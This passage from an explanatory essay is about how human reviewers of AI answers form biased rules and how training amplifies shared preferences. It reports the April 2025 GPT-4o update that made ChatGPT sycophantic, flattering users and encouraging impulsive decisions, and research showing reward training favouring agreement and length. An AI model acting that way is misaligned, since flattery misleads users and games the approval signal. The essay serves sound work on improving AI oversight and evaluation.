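| Reviewers per answer | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Five reviewers reduce the error to 4.5 points if their errors are independent, but only to 6.6 if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3. At that correlation, no number of reviewers can reduce it below 5.5, because adding people shrinks the (1 − ρ)/n term in the error variance but not the ρ term. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Here that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),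 so with a correlation of 0.3, five reviewers are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3.

The rule about long answers could by itself produce a correlation of 0.3. If half of the answers are long and every reviewer has the rule, it moves each score about 5.5 points above or below the average, which accounts for 30% of a variance of 100. This can happen without reviewers talking to one another, since they may share expectations, training cases or working conditions.

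Majority votes have the same limitation. In the invented example from the first section, a reviewer who rejects every unsourced answer is right 80% of the time. If five reviewers were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong on about 6% of answers. If all five rejected every unsourced answer, they would always agree and would be wrong on 20%.

How much pooling can help depends on the correlation between reviewers' errors, not their scores. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts' judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and suggests that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But experts who are all nearly right also agree closely, so such correlations don't prove that they share errors. To measure the correlation between errors, an organizer can use items with known answers,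 subtract the correct score from each reviewer's score, and correlate the differences.

Making a panel more varied can reduce error more than making it larger. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, going from five reviewers to ten reduces the error from 6.6 points to 6.1. Five equally accurate reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 would have an error of 5.3 points, which is lower than any number of reviewers could reach with a correlation of 0.3.

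### When each item has only one reviewer

Anthropic's early crowdworkers and the participants in PRISM judged replies in their own conversations, so each item typically had one reviewer. Every score then keeps the full 10-point error. If the verdict decides whether a customer receives an answer, it doesn't help the customer that other reviewers would have judged the answer differently.

Individual reviewers' preferences matter less in training, because a reward model learns from the whole dataset and so partly averages them out. Suppose a hundred people each label a random share of the items. If some like numbered lists and others dislike them, their preferences will mostly cancel out in the weight the reward model gives to lists. A preference for longer answers, which had the largest weight in PRISM's ratings, won't cancel out, because most participants seem to have shared it.

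How well idiosyncratic rules cancel out also depends on how evenly reviewers share the work. If each reviewer contributes a share w of the verdicts, the rules cancel out as well as they would among 1/Σw² reviewers with equal shares. For example, if one of ten reviewers gives 40% of the verdicts and the other nine split the rest evenly, the group is equivalent to only five reviewers with equal shares.

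How items are assigned to reviewers also matters. If one person reviews all the tax answers and happens to prefer short ones, no one can tell from the data whether short tax answers are better or that reviewer just likes them. Assigning items to reviewers at random prevents this.

### Models that learn a person's habits

Research from before the era of chatbots shows that a few prolific workers can strongly influence a model. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. In each, a small share of the workers wrote most of the examples, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

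The researchers trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, on each dataset. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two datasets were less than two points, and one of them could be due to chance. The model could also learn to recognize prolific workers from their text alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the five most prolific workers. It did much worse on the largest dataset, which had 380 workers.

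Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions written by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of the five groups of new workers was 12 to 23 points lower than in a random test of the same size. Results on the other datasets were mixed. To check whether some people had written harder questions, the researchers moved 10–30% of one prolific worker's examples from the test data into the training data. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both question datasets, so the model had needed exposure to the person's habits.

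In a study by Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), *Cascading Biases*, 73 crowdworkers wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and were told to make them challenging. The researchers recorded working time and keystrokes, and looked for signs of shortcuts such as copying from the passage, reusing the same wording, putting the correct answer first or taking it from the first or last sentence. They averaged these signs for each worker. Workers with stronger signs of shortcuts tended to do worse on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

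The workers who took the most shortcuts also wrote questions that were easier to answer with shortcuts. Deliberately handicapped models, including one that never received the passage and one that only compared words, did better on these questions. An ordinary model trained on them also did somewhat worse on everyone else's questions. When the researchers identified these workers with a measure that combined the traces, the model's accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% after training on the same number of questions by randomly chosen workers. Accuracy was lower for six of the seven measures, though some of the differences were tiny.

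No trace proves that a person took a shortcut, since someone may think for a long time and then type a short question. The traces were much more weakly linked to the handicapped models' success for single questions than for workers' averages, so a reviewer's overall pattern gives an organizer better evidence than one quick verdict. Passage length and the number of questions a worker had already written did little to predict shortcuts.

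The people in both studies wrote the material, whereas reviewers mostly choose between texts that a model wrote, so they leave fewer traces of themselves. Reviewers who also write the prompts are an exception, because the style of a prompt could reveal who judged the answers. A reward model could then learn that person's rules along with everyone else's. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on data from people who contributed nothing to the training data, which would also help detect this.

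### How training enlarges a shared preference

If the text doesn't reveal the reviewer, training can preserve only what reviewers have in common. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this by giving each reviewer k a bias θₖ toward some cue:

P(reviewer k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(d(A) − d(B)))).

Here r is an answer's true quality, and d is 1 if the answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Reviewer k's bias, θₖ, is the group's average bias plus that reviewer's deviation from it. The model gives an answer the same score regardless of reviewer, so the score can include the average bias but not the deviations.

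Votes alone can't show whether the average reflects a bias. Suppose citing a source adds nothing to an answer's quality, but every reviewer overrates answers with a source by one point on the scale of r. Or suppose a source really is worth one point and nobody is biased. Both cases would produce the same votes, so collecting more won't settle the question. An organizer needs outside evidence, such as items with known answers or verdicts from people known to be free of the bias.

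Votes can still show how reviewers' biases differ. As with estimates of strictness, the reviewers' assignments must partly overlap, but here the shared items must include some where only one answer has the cue.

Ferrara and colleagues tested what happens to a bias that reviewers share. They added signatures to AI answers and simulated 60 reviewers who preferred certain names. When two answers differed only in the name, these reviewers chose the one signed with a woman's name about 72% of the time. The researchers then trained a small language model on the votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. Training raised the probability the model gave women's names from 50% to 96%. For names common among Black Americans, the reviewers' preference was about 67%, and the model's probability rose from 52% to 99%. A third of the reviewers leaned the other way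 on those names, but the model still learned the majority's bias.

The preference grows because training favors whatever scores highest, and a setting called β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. If a cue adds c to the score, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing the version with the cue by e^(c/β). The reviewers' preference for women's names corresponds to a c of about 0.95, and β was 0.1, so in theory the odds rise about 13,000-fold. Training stopped long before that, at odds of about 27 to 1.

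Real reviewers' preferences had a smaller effect. In MultiPref, a public dataset, 227 people judged AI answers, with four people judging each comparison. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. DPO made the small model's answers 33% longer on average and a larger model's 22% longer. The same reviewers favored formatting such as headings and lists about as strongly, but training barely changed how often the models used it, so a strong shared rule doesn't always become obvious in a model's output.

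Developers can reduce the effect if they know which cue to discount. Ferrara and colleagues' version of DPO estimates the reviewers' bias toward a chosen cue during training. It removed 81–95% of the shift toward the favored names and about half of the added length, but it does not correct for cues that nobody has identified.

Separate reward models can also exaggerate cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred only slightly more often, 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon while keeping other features similar, and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of these pairs. For lists, the models' preference was close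 to people's, even though lists had a larger advantage in the training data (65.5%). An imbalance in the data may contribute to a model's bias, but the size of the imbalance is a poor guide to how much the model will exaggerate the cue.

Some preferences seem to get lost between the reward model and the final chatbot. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models ranked 21 principles, based on which principle won when two conflicted. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, two reward models the researchers trained ordered 14% and 21% of principle pairs differently from the human reviewers. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly higher than before training. But the researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between two answers, so training may have changed what the models write without changing how they judge.

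### What happened with GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

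*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a model can learn that "agreement is good" even from data that covers both sides of an issue. Suppose half of the users support nuclear power, half oppose it, and all of them tend to reward answers that agree with them. Combining their ratings cancels out their views on nuclear power but keeps their shared preference for agreement, and collecting more ratings would not remove it. The paper also conjectures that the bias will be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do.

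OpenAI's tests before the release failed for a related reason. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a blind spot with the training. A few expert testers, who judged the model differently, noticed something the larger trial missed. They said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

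The episode is weaker evidence about hired reviewers, because users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no instructions and may just be reporting that they enjoyed an answer. OpenAI also changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that isolate the effect of the ratings. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering of two answers only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. That flattery was crude, and people may be more receptive to subtler kinds. Training a model on human approval can also make people more likely to approve its wrong answers.

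### Disagreement worth keeping

Reviewers can disagree because they want different things, not only because some of them make errors. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging preferences produces a model for a typical user who may not exist. If 60% of reviewers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea would let models adapt their tone, format and level of detail to each user, but keep one standard for factual accuracy and safety.

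The strongest objection is that many preferences are too unstable to be worth learning. Gârbacea replies that some, such as a preferred style, are fairly steady, and that unstable ones call for better models of preference. This is reasonable for tastes a person shows repeatedly, but less convincing for judgments of harm, where removing the most inconsistent reviewers flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. A developer who personalized a model on a random verdict, or on a mistaken rule about sources, would only preserve an error.

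An organizer therefore has to tell a difference in values from an accidental rule. Buyl and colleagues distinguish three cases that can help. When principles conflict, reviewers may legitimately rank them differently. When all the relevant principles favor one answer and a reviewer picks the other, an accidental rule is more likely, although the reviewer may hold a value that the principles leave out. When no principle favors either answer, the choice could reflect taste or chance.

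Reviewers may give the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose two reviewers both reject medical answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. One believes that a chatbot should always refer people to a doctor. The other once saw a few such answers that were wrong and now treats a missing referral as a sign of error. The second reviewer's rule depends on the belief that a missing referral predicts error, so evidence against that belief should change the verdict.

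To test this, the organizer can choose 20 answers that contain no referral, have a physician confirm they are accurate, and show them to both reviewers with the physician's finding. The second reviewer should now accept most of them, while the first should still reject them.

Some reviewers will justify an accidental rule by inventing a value behind it, so the organizer should also test whether they are responding to the cue or the value. One set of answers could give reckless advice and end with "consult a professional", while another gives careful advice and explains in other words when to get help. A reviewer who cares about caution should prefer the careful answers, so one who prefers the reckless answers is probably responding to the phrase. Repeating some of the items a few weeks later would show whether the preference lasts.

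If reviewers disagree about values, a majority vote only shows which side had more people on the panel. When they disagree about tone or detail, the developer can let users choose. For a question like medical referrals, someone with the authority to set policy should decide and add the decision to the instructions. Either way, the organizer should store every individual verdict with a coded reviewer ID, because nobody can recover how the vote split, or who was on which side, from a file that contains only the majority's choice.

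## Correcting a reviewer's rule

Once an organizer knows that a reviewer's rule comes from a mistake and not a difference in values, the simplest remedy is to tell the reviewer. Other remedies change the job more, such as training reviewers on selected cases, rewriting the instructions, having an AI help with the checking, or replacing one of the reviewers' questions with an automated check. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and most can lead the reviewer to replace the old rule with a new one.

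### Right answers or valid cues

The most obvious feedback is the correct verdict after each case, which psychologists call outcome feedback. People can learn from it when the task is simple. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) describes a 1965 experiment in which 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the right answer after each. They ranked the cues correctly within 20 predictions. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the predictive value of the best cue and the useless one. The nurses then needed more than 40 predictions to rank the cues correctly, so replacing a rule took longer than forming one.

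Telling people the right answers can also do harm. In a 1973 experiment with 30 students, learning the result of every prediction made their judgments worse, probably because even a useful rule often fails and people change it when it does. In the invented example, rejecting unsourced answers has some value, yet half of the rejected answers are sound. A reviewer who hears about three wrong rejections in a row may drop the rule without good reason. This feedback should work better against a useless rule. If someone checked the rejected answers, the reviewer who rejects every answer that restates the question would learn that 32 of 40 rejections a week were wrong.

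In cognitive feedback, the organizer shows reviewers which cues predict the correct verdict, which cues they rely on, or both side by side, rather than commenting on single verdicts. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research in 1989 and concluded that cognitive feedback improves judgment by telling people which cues are valid, not by describing their own habits.

In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992), Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later the students received one of four kinds of feedback, or none, and made predictions again. Students who learned how the cues related to wins did better than those who got no feedback, but students who saw only how they themselves had weighted the cues did not. Showing students both kinds of information brought no further gain.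 Balzer, Hammer and colleagues got the same result with 323 students in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), and presenting the feedback as numbers or graphs made little difference.

An organizer could therefore save a lot of work by giving every reviewer the same short list of which cues are valid and which are useless. Estimating each reviewer's weights is still useful for finding out who needs correcting. Showing the weights to a reviewer who denies using a rule may also help, though the baseball experiments didn't test that.

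Medical studies suggest that this kind of feedback works on experienced people too. In a 1992 trial that Holzworth summarizes, seven physicians used a computer program that taught them a diagnostic rule through cognitive feedback. They also heard a lecture and received regular reports on how common the disease was. Seven others heard only the lecture. On real patients, the first group's judgments improved more and moved closer to the rule, while the lecture-only group's moved further from it. The groups were tiny and the first received three interventions at once, but the result suggests that a lecture alone may not correct a reviewer's rule.

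The wording of feedback matters when both the cues and the verdicts are yes-or-no, as in much review work. In such tasks, extra feedback has often failed to help or has even made judgments worse. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) describes three experiments in which it did help, as long as people could use it to work out whether each cue made a "yes" more or less likely. "Answers without a source are wrong more often" is therefore better feedback than "Sources have a weight of 1.7."

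Feedback should also be about the work. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. They suggest that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. Telling reviewers that they are the strictest person on the team could easily cause that shift.

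The advantage of cognitive feedback may be smaller in review work than in the laboratory. In *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, Adelman found that cognitive feedback beat outcome feedback when the subject matter gave people no hint about which cues mattered. AI answers are full of such hints, some of them misleading. Cognitive feedback also covers only the cues on the analyst's list. In a 1988 study, 36 students used outcome feedback to discover cues that nobody had pointed out to them, and they did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments. Reviewers who can investigate a few of their own errors may likewise find cues that the analyst missed.

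### Lessons on where the model fails

Onboarding takes more preparation. Before starting the real work, reviewers go through selected cases that show where the model does well and badly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated most of the preparation in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In earlier work, members of the same team had asked people to describe for themselves the kinds of cases where an AI did much better or worse than humans, and only half described them correctly. The 2023 method gives reviewers the descriptions instead.

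One way to correct a reviewer's rule requires a set of cases with known answers and people's decisions on them with and without the AI. Software looks for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do. A language model describes each group in a sentence, and the description becomes a rule such as "ignore the AI on these."

Participants did a few practice examples and then read a card with basic facts about the AI. For the main task, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, the card said that the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%. It also said that the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. Each lesson then had three steps:

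1. The participant judged an example, with the AI's answer on view.
2. The participant learned whether they and the AI had been right.
3. The participant read the rule for that kind of case, saw how accurate people and the AI were on it, and could browse more examples.

Participants repeated the lessons whose examples they had got wrong. Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.2% compared with no onboarding.

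Onboarding had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5. This was surprising because Mozannar and colleagues had deliberately included subjects in which the model was much better or much worse than its average. Without onboarding, showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI made them less accurate. The contrast suggests that reviewers need to learn why a recommendation applies, but two tasks are too few to say when onboarding works.

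The lessons also go out of date, so the organizer has to collect new data after each major update to the model. Even while a lesson is current, reviewers can rely on it too much. Someone who learns that the AI is good at images with many traffic lights may stop checking those images, even though the AI gets one in ten of them wrong.

### Settling hard cases in writing

If reviewers apply different rules to the same kind of output, the problem may be the instructions. The organizer can collect the cases reviewers disagree on, have someone determine the right verdict for each, and add those decisions to the guidelines. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect, but it suggests how to apply the remedy well.

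A new guideline usually describes the case that prompted it too literally or too broadly. Mozannar and colleagues' software deals with the same problem when it describes a group of images. It finds the image outside the group that best fits the draft description and the image inside the group that fits it worst. A language model then rewrites the description to account for both. In one example, the draft was "highway during the night", which omitted that the roads were nearly empty. The best-fitting image outside the group showed a busy city street, so the final description specified an uncongested highway.

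People can correct a draft guideline by hand. Suppose it says "Reject any answer that states a dose without a source." This would wrongly reject an answer that only repeats the dose in the user's question. Some reviewers would also wrongly accept an unsourced answer that recommends "two tablets" because they won't think of that as a dose. The revised guideline might be "Reject any answer that recommends an amount of medicine, in any unit, unless it cites a source for that amount." Both cases can be listed beneath it as examples.

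Having reviewers talk until they agree is a risky way to settle cases. In another 1973 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, 48 pairs of students made predictions together. Students who had relied only on a valid cue began to use a useless one as well when their partners relied on it. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before any discussion, and someone should check the facts. Written reasons can also make reviewers more consistent, which helps only if they are applying the right rule. In a 1983 experiment, having to justify their judgments made people more consistent when the cues were weak and they got no feedback, as is usual in review work.

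Reviewers also have to follow the guideline. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave students a rule that was right 70% of the time. Students did best when the researchers warned them that they would probably do poorly without the rule, or when no money was at stake. Those who could earn cash for correct answers, or a prize for being the best judge, changed strategy more often after a mistake and did worse. An organizer who introduces an imperfect rule should say how often it fails, and should probably not run an accuracy contest at the same time.

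Reviewers disagree on some questions even with careful definitions. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla et al., 2026) describes how a company reviews AI-generated video ads for products. Reviewers answer six questions, with written rules for what falls under each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.80 on which scenes to replace and 0.61 on whether the product looked right, but 0.26 on the script and 0.11 on where captions should go. More guidelines might improve agreement on captions, but the reviewers may simply have different tastes.

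### Help from an AI, with and without its verdict

Reviewers often use a poor cue because checking the facts would take too long. An AI assistant can do some of the research for them, but it can also lead them to adopt agreeing with the assistant as a new rule.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's work to show reviewers, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual reviewers working alone were right on 75.1%. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its accuracy on these was 60.5%, lower than the reviewers'.

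The researchers divided reviewers into ten groups of about 72, who saw different parts of the assistant's work. The main results were:

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
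| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| All of that plus confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Arguments for two opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing the reasoning and verdict helped most when the assistant was right and misled reviewers most when it was wrong. Reviewers relied on it too much despite having read several warnings that the material could be misleading. The search results and quotations were the only format that helped when the assistant was right, did no harm when it was wrong and significantly improved overall accuracy. Reviewers using that format were 73.3% accurate, compared with 69.3% for those without help, although the two unassisted figures in the table imply an average nearer 67%.

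Showing reviewers quotations instead of a verdict lets them judge the evidence rather than copy the assistant's answer. The assistant still influences their judgment, because it chose the quotations and could have left out the ones that mattered. Even when its verdict was wrong, some of its evidence may have been good.

The benefit didn't last. By a later round, reviewers from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced the overall odds of a correct rating by about 27%. An organizer who tests an assistant on new reviewers should test it again after a few months and consider removing it.

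Jain and colleagues also changed which sentences people reviewed. They used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and the majority verdict of several people on the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The majority verdict was right on about 200 of the 280 (71.3%), compared with 169 for the assistant, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had quotations to help them, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

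This works only if the assistant's confidence correlates with its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of items. The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which items these were, and it had no predictive value on tasks that involved detecting deception.

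### Two suggestions, or smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly higher than the model's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from people accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, an increase that chance could explain. The questions the model answered correctly were only 38% of the total but account for about two thirds of the overall gain. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. An organizer who shows two answers should at least randomize their order, so that the model's top answer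 doesn't always come first.

In the other method, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered the parts the model was unsure about, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers found no such difference between questions the model had originally got right and those it had got wrong. They attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, but they write elsewhere that people did see its proposed answers to the parts, so their explanation is uncertain even if the result is correct.

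Results varied by task. Splitting the question raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It made no difference in detecting deception and lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from very few questions, at most about 15 for the science set. In the deception task, given a conversation in which an AI might have been deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced subquestions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Before reviewers start on a split task, someone should check that the parts together still cover the original question.

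### Closer agreement and the common anchor

The company that reviews video ads went further and put an AI's findings into the review form. Five employees reviewed 120 ads, each four or five scenes long. AI judges had listed possible problems in each ad, and reviewers had to accept or reject every one and could add their own.

Agarwaal and colleagues then had two people review 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. On average, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, compared with 58% for the majority of reviewers who saw the findings. One of the two had reviewed the ads with the findings two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes then and 19% with the findings hidden. A typical review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without, but the extra time doesn't explain the gap, because even in hidden-findings reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, the reviewers marked only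 35% of scenes.

The AI's findings also increased agreement among reviewers. In scenes that more than one person had seen, 90% of the product problems the AI had missed were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of the problems it had flagged.

This could mean that the findings improved people's judgment. An extra pocket on a pair of trousers, for example, is easy to overlook but obvious once somebody points it out. Reviewers didn't accept every finding, since they rejected 153 of the 187 about pronunciation. The findings may also have kept people alert. Without findings, the reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, compared with 61% and 59% with findings.

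Agreement would also have risen if reviewers had all accepted the same false findings. They accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products. In a separate test on 120 scenes, labeled by people who hadn't seen the AI's output, 26 of its 56 flags (46%) were right. Whether this gap shows over-reliance depends on how many scenes in the ads were really faulty.

In the separate test, the AI flagged 26 of 29 faulty scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. In the ads, it flagged 70% of scenes. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of the ads' scenes were faulty and 84% of its flags were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of the flags, so in that case they were, if anything, too skeptical. If instead only 24% of the scenes were faulty, as in the test, at most about a third of the flags were right and reviewers accepted far too many. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell which is closer to the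 truth, because nobody labeled the ads' scenes independently.

The common anchor is easier to see in another experiment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, with five people labeling each quotation. Without help, all five applied only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When the form highlighted those labels in advance, all five applied 38% of them.

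The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels. It scored 0.47 out of 1 when workers had labeled without help and 0.79 when they had seen its choices as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the score rose only because the workers' labels moved toward them. The suggestions didn't save time, though workers felt more confident. An organizer who uses labels made with an assistant's help to evaluate that assistant, or a similar model, will get an inflated score.

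Showing reviewers the same findings may improve their judgment or only anchor them to the same view. To tell which, the organizer can plant some false findings among the real ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers accept. The organizer can also hide the findings on a random share of the work, then compare the verdicts made with and without them against established answers. Better still, reviewers can give their own verdict before they see the findings, which takes longer but preserves an independent opinion.

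### Questions a program can answer

Sometimes the best correction is to have a program do the checking instead of the reviewer. A program can run code, add up a column of figures or test whether a link opens. Anthropic's early crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, and a simple automated check would have removed the problem without changing anyone's habits.

The program should make narrow checks and leave other judgments to people. Jain and colleagues' assistant guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the cited web page. It warned reviewers that it couldn't guarantee that the page was trustworthy or that the quotation supported the claim. Agarwaal and colleagues took a similar approach to captions. Reviewers rarely agreed about where captions should go, and a model choosing among five positions repeated its choice only 55% of the time. The team therefore measured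 whether captions covered faces, how cluttered the background was and how well the text stood out. These measurements gave stable results, though a caption can do well on all of them and still look bad.

A program also needs testing on the errors it is supposed to find. To detect mispronounced words, the company compared the script with a transcript produced by speech-recognition software. A more advanced program can be worse at this job because it is better at predicting the intended word, and many recent programs write that word instead of the one spoken. Two newer programs reproduced the script on 30% and 46% of the lines with errors, compared with 6% for the one the company chose.

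Reviewers may treat a passed check as proof that the whole output is fine, and organizers can make the same mistake. If the company had skipped the script question whenever its AI judge found nothing wrong, it would have left the question out of 60 of the 88 reviews in which people reported a problem with the script.

### The case for leaving reviewers alone

Every remedy so far makes reviewers more alike, which is a drawback when their differences reflect knowledge that isn't in the guidelines. A nurse who reviews medical answers may know that a particular phrase worries patients, and a reviewer from one region may know that a legal term means something different there. An analyst who estimates cue weights would record such knowledge as unexplained variation. The five experts who could recognize AI-written articles succeeded as a group partly because they used different rules. Schroeder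 and colleagues also point out that in some research, different readings of a text are valuable in themselves, and that assistance is likely to reduce them.

The objection is a strong one against correcting people merely because they disagree with their colleagues, but weaker against correcting a rule that fails on items with known answers. People also tend to trust their own exceptions to a rule too much. In the 1986 experiments with the 70% rule, people who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less than others did and got worse results.

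A sensible compromise is to let reviewers override a guideline if they record why, and then check the overrides. Suppose a nurse overrides the guideline on 30 answers in a month, and an independent physician agrees with the nurse on 22. If wrongly overriding the guideline is as bad as wrongly following it, the overrides improved the judgments, because they were right more than half the time. The nurse's reasons for those 22 are candidates for the next version of the guidelines. If the physician had agreed with only 8, the nurse's rule would need correcting, even if it came from long experience.

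Organizers can also give the new guideline to only half of the reviewers at first. The other half then serve as a comparison, and a mistake in the guideline won't spread to the whole team before anyone notices.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Likely problem | Remedy to try | New rule to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer relies on a cue that doesn't predict errors | An idiosyncratic rule | Show which cues are valid, which way they point, and cases where the old rule fails | Treating a valid cue as proof |
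| The whole team relies on such a cue | A shared rule, perhaps from common training cases | The same feedback for everyone, plus a new set of starting cases | Everyone adopting the same new cue |
| A reviewer contradicts their own earlier verdicts, and no cue has a strong weight | Inconsistency | A clearer question, shorter sessions and a brief written reason for each verdict | Reasons that turn into a formula |
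| Reviewers are each consistent but disagree about one kind of case | The instructions leave a priority open | Settle some cases and write a guideline with near misses | Matching new cases to the examples by appearance |
| Reviewers miss errors on one kind of question | They don't know where the model fails | A short lesson with examples and accuracy figures | Skimming everything outside the lesson |
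| Reviewers miss errors that take research to find | Checking takes too long | Search results and quotations, without a verdict | Taking the supplied quotation as sufficient |
| Agreement rises after AI findings appear | Better judgment or a common anchor | Planted false findings and a random share of work without findings | Accepting whatever the AI flags |
| Errors that a program could verify get through | People are doing a machine's job | A program tested on known errors | Taking "passed" to mean correct |

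### One reviewer, from detection to retest

The reviewer in the invented example who rejects every answer that begins by restating the question shows how the steps fit together.

To detect a bad rule, the organizer audits 30 answers the reviewer rejected and 30 the reviewer accepted. Six in each group are faulty, so the rejections are no better than random.

The organizer compares the week's verdicts and finds that almost all the rejected answers open by restating the question, while almost none of the accepted ones do. To check that the restatement is the reason, the organizer takes 20 sound answers that the reviewer rejected, deletes the restatement from 10, and mixes all 20 into the reviewer's work a few weeks later. The reviewer accepts 9 of the 10 edited answers and rejects all 10 unedited ones. When asked, the reviewer recalls that two early answers that opened with a restatement were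 wrong, and that the restatement had seemed like stalling.

The organizer tells the reviewer that 20% of answers are faulty whether or not they restate the question, while 50% of unsourced answers are faulty, compared with about 11% of sourced ones. The reviewer looks at several sound answers that restate the question and several faulty ones that don't. Rejecting all unsourced answers would be no more accurate than accepting them all, so the organizer asks the reviewer to look up the facts in those answers instead. At five minutes each, checking the week's 48 unsourced answers takes four hours.

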